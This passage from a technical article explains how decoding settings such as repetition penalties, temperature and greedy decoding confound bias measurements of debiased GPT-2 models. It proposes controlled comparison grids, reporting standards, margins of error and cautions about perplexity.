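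The strength of a repetition penalty depends on the logit offset, and a debiasing method can shift that offset by accident.

In the DExperts formula, the offsets of the expert and the anti-expert cancel if they are equal. Fine-tuning does nothing to keep them equal. If they drift apart by 5, then with α = 2 every logit of the treated model moves by 10. Consider a repeated word with an original logit of 13, at θ = 1.2:

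| Logit of the repeated word | Penalty divides its odds by |
|---|---|
| 13 (no shift) | 8.7 |
| 23 (shifted up by 10) | 46 |
| 3 (shifted down by 10) | 1.6 |

The paper would report θ = 1.2 in every case. Liu and colleagues ran DExperts without a penalty, so such a shift could not have affected their results, but it could affect the results of anyone who later adds a penalty to the method.

A method that multiplies probabilities, as GeDi does, may apply the repetition penalty to log-probabilities instead of raw logits. A penalty of θ = 1.2 would then divide the odds of a repeated word with probability 0.5 by only 1.15. Krause and colleagues avoided this by setting the highest logit to 10 in all models, so the same penalty divides the odds of a repeated top word by 5.3 in every model, treated or not.

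The risk follows from the formula, and the experiments by Hollows show that it exists in ordinary models. None of these papers measures the offset before and after debiasing, so its size in practice is unknown.

### Text that ends sooner

A debiasing method can also change when a text ends. Krause and colleagues noticed that their detoxifying version of GeDi sometimes produced very short texts that stopped mid-sentence. They suggest that the guiding model could not assign a high probability to a text being non-toxic until the text had ended, so it steered generation towards ending early. They corrected this by setting a high starting probability that the text was non-toxic.

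The correction matters for measurement because a shorter text has fewer chances to contain something toxic. Kumar, Ma and Zeligson include a continuation that ends early among their successful examples of removing political bias. Cutting off a biased sentence removes the bias from the output, but a lower length limit would do the same.

### A method that works at one setting

A method may also have a real effect that depends on the decoding settings. In the invented model from earlier, group A has one likely negative word and group B has 40 unlikely ones. Suppose a debiasing method lowers the probability of group A's negative word from 0.30 to 0.15 and adds the difference to the main neutral word, without changing group B's probabilities.

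| Temperature | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B more negative by 10 points | B more negative by 25 points |
| 0.5 | A more negative by 41 points | A more negative by 7 points |
| Greedy | None | None |

The method removes more than four-fifths of the gap at a temperature of 0.5, makes the gap two and a half times as large at 1, and changes nothing under greedy decoding. Even a researcher who matched the settings perfectly could report any of these results.

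The GPT-2 studies offer little evidence on how often this happens, because each reports its main comparison at a single decoding setting. Schick and colleagues used a beam width of 3, as did the replication. Liu and colleagues varied the strength of their method but kept p at 0.9.

Tuning a debiasing method can make it more dependent on one decoding setting. *ROBBIE* searched for instructions to make a model's text less biased. Over ten rounds, it used another language model to rewrite the instructions, scored the text that each one produced, and kept the best five. If all the scored text is sampled at one temperature, the search will favour instructions that work at that temperature, whether or not they work at another.

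## How to compare models without the confound

A fair test of a debiasing method compares the original and debiased models under the same decoding settings, and repeats the comparison under several different settings. If the debiased model needs different settings, the original model has to be run under those too. Otherwise, nobody can tell how much of the change in measured bias comes from the settings.

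### A grid with the original model as a control

A workable design has five steps:

1. Set the temperature to 1 and turn everything else off: repetition penalty (θ = 1), n-gram blocking, top-k and top-p. Hugging Face's generate function needs top-k turned off explicitly.
2. Generate texts from both models with the same prompts and the same number of new tokens.
3. Change one setting at a time, for example the temperature to 0.7 or p to 0.9, and run both models again.
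4. Add the combination of settings that users will actually get, if the model has users.
5. If the debiasing method comes with its own settings, run the original model under them, and run the method without them.

The comparison starts with repetition penalties and n-gram blocking turned off because they act directly on pronouns and group names, and because the same penalty value θ can be mild on one model and severe on another. A researcher who needs a penalty can use a subtractive one, whose strength doesn't depend on the logit offset.

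Here is an invented set of results, with the share of negative texts for each group:

| Setting | Original: women | Original: men | Gap | Debiased: women | Debiased: men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 30% | 22% | 8 points | 25% | 21% | 4 points |
| Temperature 0.7 | 24% | 12% | 12 points | 22% | 12% | 10 points |
| Temperature 0.7, θ = 1.2 | 27% | 22% | 5 points | 26% | 21% | 5 points |

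Suppose a paper compared the original model without a repetition penalty to the debiased model with one, both at a temperature of 0.7. It would report that the gap fell from 12 points to 5. But the original model also has a gap of 5 points with the penalty, so the debiasing method contributed nothing at that setting. At a temperature of 1, the method does halve the gap.

Each group's rate matters as much as the gap between groups. In this example, the repetition penalty narrows the original model's gap mainly by making the texts about men more negative, which few people would call an improvement.

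A full grid soon becomes too large. Four temperatures, four values of p, three of θ, three of n and three text lengths make 432 combinations for each model. Akyürek and colleagues advise picking a plausible and representative subset. Evaluators can also sample the grid, as Debevc and colleagues did with their political questionnaire. They drew 300 configurations from eight factors, such as language and the order of the options, and estimated how much of the variation in the score each factor caused. None of their factors was a decoding setting, but the same approach would work for temperature or θ.

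### What to report

Akyürek and colleagues propose a standard table, with a row for each combination of prompts and decoding settings and a column for each scorer. Their example uses GPT-3, with five continuations per prompt. These are its female-to-male ratios for BOLD, turned so that each scorer has a row:

| Scorer | Temperature 1, 10 new tokens | Temperature 1, 30 new tokens | Temperature 0.6, 10 new tokens | Temperature 0.6, 30 new tokens |
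|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regard | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Toxicity (Detoxify) | 1.83 | 1.62 | 1.60 | 1.61 |
| Toxicity (Perspective API) | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Sentiment (VADER) | 1.25 | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.27 |
| Sentiment (DistilBERT) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The full version does the same for the templates by Nozza and colleagues and includes a column for human ratings of a sample. Anyone who proposes a debiasing method would fill in the table before and after applying it, or add the percentage changes in brackets.

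Testing on a second prompt set can show that the effect of decoding settings depends on the prompts, which BOLD alone would not reveal. On BOLD, the Detoxify ratio was highest with 10 tokens at a temperature of 1. On the other templates, the same settings gave the lowest ratio, 1.22, and it rose to 1.88 with 30 tokens at a temperature of 0.6.

The table needs three additions before it can expose a confound. It contains only ratios, so readers can't tell whether either group's texts became more or less toxic. It has no margins of error. And its settings column lists only temperature and text length, so two runs with different repetition penalties would look identical.

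Masoudian and colleagues ask for more: the program that ran the model, its version and the complete generation configuration. For open-ended text from GPT-2, a minimal list would be:

- the exact model, such as "gpt2" on Hugging Face, with its parameter count
- the generation program and its version
- the decoding method, with temperature, top-k, top-p and beam width, including any that are off
- θ and n, the kind of penalty, and whether each covers the prompt
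- the maximum number of new tokens and the average number generated
- the number of prompts and of texts per prompt
- the scorer, its threshold, and whether it read the prompt as well as the continuation

Most of this fits in one configuration file. Publishing the generated texts as well takes little effort and lets others measure repetition and length or apply a different scorer.

### How many texts are enough

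Even a perfectly matched comparison can mislead if it rests on too few texts. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, roughly how far an estimate typically falls from its true value by chance. For a rate p estimated from n independent texts, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With a negative rate of 20 percent and 1,000 texts per group, the standard error of each group's rate is √(0.2 × 0.8/1000), or about 1.3 percentage points. A gap between two groups involves two such rates, so its standard error is √2 times as large. The difference between two models' gaps involves four rates, so its standard error is twice that of a single rate.

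| Quantity | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| One group's rate | 1.3 points | ±2.5 points |
| Gap between two groups | 1.8 points | ±3.5 points |
| Change in the gap between two models | 2.5 points | ±5.0 points |

A debiasing method would have to change the gap by about five points for the result to be distinguishable from noise. The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so narrowing it to one point takes about 25,000 texts per group from each model.

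Testing a grid of decoding settings also raises the chance of a false positive. If a method has no effect and a researcher tests it at 12 settings, each with a 5 percent false positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent, assuming the tests are independent. A researcher who names the main setting in advance is not tempted to feature whichever one worked.

### Texts from the same prompt are not independent

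The table above assumes 1,000 independent texts, but most studies generate many texts from each of a few prompts. If GPT-2 tends to write something hostile after one template, most of that template's texts will share the tendency. With m texts per prompt and a correlation of ρ between texts from the same prompt, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten templates and 100 texts per template, a ρ of only 0.05 multiplies the variance of a rate by 5.95, which raises its standard error from 1.3 to 3.1 points. The 1,000 texts then give about as much information as 168 independent ones. The 1.3-point standard error is right only for claims limited to those ten templates.

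Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for such grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test, which asks several questions about each passage. Miller also separates the two sources of noise. For n prompts with K texts each, the variance of the average score is

(variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt / K) / n

Generating more texts per prompt reduces only the second term. In Miller's example, a model's chances of success on different questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Taking two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and taking six cuts it by five-ninths. No number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds, so any further reduction requires more questions.

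*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) measured how much a bias audit gains from using many prompt templates instead of one. The study repeatedly drew small audits of 200 responses per model from a pool of 641,600, which covered eight language models and 200 stereotypes phrased through 401 templates. It then compared each audit's score with the score from a much larger set. Audits that used a single template were off by 10.6 points on average and put two models in the wrong order 20.6 percent of the time. Audits that sampled at random across templates were off by 1.9 points and got the order wrong 4.8 percent of the time. These were multiple-choice answers from recent models, so the figures won't carry over to GPT-2, but sampling across templates should still give more accurate scores and rankings.

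Resampling whole prompts gives an honest margin of error:

1. Draw prompts at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. If the prompts come in pairs that differ only in the group, draw pairs.
2. For each prompt drawn, take all its texts from both models.
3. Recalculate the rates, the gaps and the change in the gap.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the changes is the margin.

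With only ten templates, this margin is itself rough and usually too narrow. The remedy is more templates.

Keeping each prompt's texts together for both models also makes the comparison more precise. A prompt that draws biased text from one model usually does the same with the other, and this shared effect cancels when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. If the two models' scores have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller gives a reduction of a third for this case, but the paper's own formula gives a half.) Averaging the answers to each problem reduces the error further. On a coding test with 164 problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a paired comparison at 4 points without averaging and 1 or 2 with it.

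One can check the whole procedure by running the original model twice with different random seeds and comparing the two runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test and also resamples whole questions. If the two runs differ by as much as the debiased model differs from the original, the experiment hasn't shown that debiasing had an effect. *evalci* (2026) notes that, with sampling, two runs of one model can differ by more than the published scores of two different models.

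In *Metrics for What, Metrics for Whom*, Delobelle, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) reviewed 146 papers that introduce bias measures. Most don't discuss reliability, although the number that do is given as 28 in the text and 59 in the table.

### Which texts count

Researchers also have to decide which generated texts count toward the score. Akyürek and colleagues generated 20 continuations for each of BOLD's race prompts and ranked them by toxicity. When they kept only the most toxic continuation for each prompt, the ratio of toxicity for Hispanic and Latino Americans to that for European Americans was 1.32. When they included the ten most toxic, it fell to 1.05. For women and men, the ratio fell from 1.14 with the most toxic text to 1.03 with the five most toxic.

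The worst text matters to a company that worries about a single appalling output, and the average matters to someone who wants to know what the model usually writes. A paper should pick one in advance and preferably report both. It should also use the same number of texts per prompt for every model, because the worst of 25 texts tends to be worse than the worst of 10, even from the same model.

### The same settings for everyone, or the best for each?

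Researchers disagree about which settings make a comparison fair. Some think every model should run under the same settings. *GPTBIAS* (2023) used a temperature of 0.5, a repetition penalty of 1.3 and a maximum length of 512 for all its models. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, also fixed the sampling procedure, to isolate the effect of the model. Their results support this choice. When they gave GPT-2 five BOLD prompts and raised the temperature from 0.5 to 1, the share of negative sentences rose from 4.6 to 15.6 percent.

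The same setting can still affect models differently. A repetition penalty of 1.3 is far more severe on the smallest GPT-2 than on the 774-million-parameter version. In *GPTBIAS*, some models ran in Hugging Face's library and others through OpenAI's interface, which offers subtractive penalties, so it's unclear what 1.3 meant for those models. With only one shared setting, two groups may also happen to score the same, or a method may work unusually well.

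The opposite position is to run each model the way people will use it. The best evidence for testing under realistic conditions comes from *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024), which gave seven chat models short artificial tests of gender bias and three longer tasks: writing bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users, and exercises for English learners. Of the three Llama 2 models, the 13-billion-parameter one was the least biased on all three versions of the artificial test. On the longer tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected by chance. The longer tasks also disagreed with one another, so a realistic test has to match one particular use.

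Lum and colleagues varied the task, not the decoding settings, but their argument also applies to settings. If a product runs at a temperature of 0.7 with a penalty, users never see what the model would write at a temperature of 1 without the penalty. However, testing each model with its product's settings compares whole products, so it can show that the new system produces less biased text but not that the debiasing method is the reason.

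Tuning also lets researchers favour their own method, even unintentionally. If they try twenty settings for the debiased model and one for the original, they will probably find a setting that makes the debiased model look better than it is. For a fair comparison, researchers can try the same number of settings for both models and choose by text quality, without looking at the bias scores.

Claims about a debiasing method are better tested by running all models under the same decoding settings, as long as several settings are used. Claims about a product should be tested first under its deployed settings, with the original model run under them as a control. The grid above covers both cases and requires a few more runs of a small model.

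### Scoring probabilities instead of text

The third position is to avoid decoding altogether. StereoSet and *CrowS-Pairs* (2020) contain pairs of nearly identical sentences, one of which expresses a stereotype. A StereoSet pair describes an Iranian man as either a "terrorist" or a "hardworking" individual. A pair in the second dataset is about alcoholics who live in either trailer parks or mansions. The score is

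100 × (pairs in which the model finds the stereotyped sentence more likely) / (all pairs)

and 50 means no overall preference. The score needs no random draws, but the choice of sentences still adds uncertainty.

These scores have problems too. As Delobelle and colleagues note, the original CrowS-Pairs scoring works only for models that fill in hidden words, such as BERT, so GPT-2 needs a substitute, such as the product of its next-token probabilities. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) replaced the original scoring even for BERT-like models because of doubts about its calibration. The quality of the sentences also varies. According to the CrowS-Pairs paper itself, annotators validated 80 percent of the examples they checked from CrowS-Pairs and 62 percent of those from StereoSet.

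The score also doesn't measure the size of each preference. A model that assigns the stereotyped sentence a 1 percent higher probability counts the same as one that assigns it a probability 100 times higher. A debiasing method could cut a 100-fold preference to a twofold one without changing the score, although the generated text might improve a great deal.

Lum and colleagues point out that when a test measures how often male and female words come directly after "The accountant is", counting them in many samples gives the same answer as reading the model's probabilities. This holds only for plain sampling, and it isn't guaranteed when the test judges a whole paragraph.

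Cao and colleagues tested the agreement for longer text. For each model, they measured how much scores varied between groups, on StereoSet and in continuations of BOLD prompts. They then correlated the two measures across models:

| Score for the generated text | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype classifier | −0.32 | −0.18 | 0.10 |
| Regard | −0.21 | −0.08 | Not measured |

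None of these correlations is statistically significant, and most are below zero. The sample is too small for them to be strong evidence that the two approaches measure different things, though they are often cited as such. Only 12 of the study's 19 models were suitable for generating text. With 12 models, a correlation must reach about 0.58 to be significant, so the study could easily miss a moderate agreement.

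Part of the disagreement also came from mismatched tests. When Cao and colleagues restricted both measures to the same racial groups, the correlation with regard rose from −0.08 to 0.19. The correlation rose more for another measure, which uses the distances between a model's internal representations of words. When they replaced its pleasant and unpleasant words with non-toxic and toxic ones, its correlation with the toxicity of generated text about gender rose from 0.21 to 0.91. This is one result among many, but it suggests that a score computed without generating text can track bias in generated text if both target the same kind of bias.

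Studies of other tasks give further reasons for caution. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that CrowS-Pairs corresponded only weakly to bias in classifying people's biographies by occupation. In *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, Felkner, Lim and May (2025) studied debiasing directly, using stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people and two versions of GPT-2, the original and one trained further on posts from that community. One score compared sentence probabilities. The other was based on whether the model, after further training on the task, judged that a statement such as "James is queer" implies a stereotype about James. On both scores, 50 is neutral and higher is more stereotyped.

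| Model | Probability score, before and after | Implication score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 68.3 → 45.1 | 57.9 → 56.2 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 55.8 → 38.7 | 59.9 → 72.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 66.2 → 36.7 | 60.5 → 48.3 |

The medium model seems to improve on the first score, but this is doubtful because the score moved from 6 points above neutral to 11 points below, which is farther from neutral. The model gets clearly worse on the second score, but Felkner and colleagues trained each model for that task only once, and judging whether one sentence implies another is not the same as generating text freely.

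Probability scores are therefore more useful alongside generated text than in place of it. If a debiasing method improves both the probability scores and the scores for generated text, a decoding confound is unlikely to explain the result. If only the scores for generated text improve, the decoding settings are worth rechecking, though the method may simply affect something the sentence pairs don't test.

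### What greedy decoding hides

Greedy decoding is much better suited to comparing programs that run the same model than to testing a model for bias. It produces real text without random draws, so any difference between two programs' output must come from the software. Masoudian and colleagues recommend it for such comparisons.

In the invented model with groups A and B, the most likely word was neutral for both groups, so greedy decoding hid the gap between them and the effect of debiasing. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) makes the general point that when the single greedy text is safe, the measured risk for that prompt is zero, however risky the sampled texts are.

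The same limit affects research on memorisation. Researchers test whether a model can reproduce passages from its training data by giving it the beginning of a passage and checking what it writes next. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that greedy decoding systematically misses passages that sampling would reveal, and that the shortfall grows with model size.

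Greedy decoding can also exaggerate a small difference, as in the earlier example of the nurse and the teacher. Miller warns against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions, from one third to 1. Switching from sampling to a temperature of 0 raises its average score from 67 to 75 percent and increases the variance between questions, which repeated sampling can't reduce, fivefold.

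A greedy run can still be one row of the grid, especially if some users decode that way. It shouldn't be the only row.

### Checking quality when repetition differs

A debiasing method that ruins the text is of little use, so papers usually report a measure of quality next to the bias score. The most common is perplexity, which another language model calculates from the probabilities it gives to the N tokens of the text:

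perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Language models find repetition very predictable, so a text that loops gets a low perplexity, which is supposed to be a sign of fluency.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, demonstrated this with 1,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. They copied the last four tokens of each paragraph and added them to the end, over and over, then scored the results with the 774-million-parameter GPT-2:

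| Copies added | Perplexity | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.8 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 15.5 | 16.5% |
| 20 | 10.7 | 28.7% |
| 30 | 8.1 | 37.8% |

Perplexity alone can rate nonsense above real text, because lower perplexity counts as better. In another test, He and colleagues randomly strung together common four-token phrases, such as "in the middle of" and "the top of the". When they used only the ten most common phrases, the text had a perplexity of 4.5, compared with 25.6 for the real paragraphs in that test.

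Perplexity can mislead a debiasing study when the original and debiased models differ in how much they repeat themselves. If only the debiased model has a repetition penalty, its perplexity will probably be higher because it no longer loops, and researchers may conclude that debiasing damaged its fluency. If they choose each model's settings by lowest perplexity, they may select settings that produce loops. Matching the models on perplexity doesn't solve this, because a fluent text and a partly looping one can have the same score.

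The choice of scoring model adds a further bias. He et al. generated text with GPT-2 models of different sizes and scored it with different models. When the smallest GPT-2 did the scoring, its own text got a better perplexity (21.1) than text from the 774-million-parameter version (24.4). OPT-2.7B, a larger model from a different family, reversed the ranking, giving the smallest model's text 24.2 and the larger model's 17.2. A study of GPT-2 should therefore compute perplexity with a model from another family.

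He and colleagues also recommend reporting the share of repeated four-token sequences, which makes the loops immediately visible. When comparing groups, it is worth calculating that share and the average text length separately for each group. Having people rate a few hundred texts without knowing which model wrote each one is slower, but with these ratings a model doesn't score better by repeating itself.
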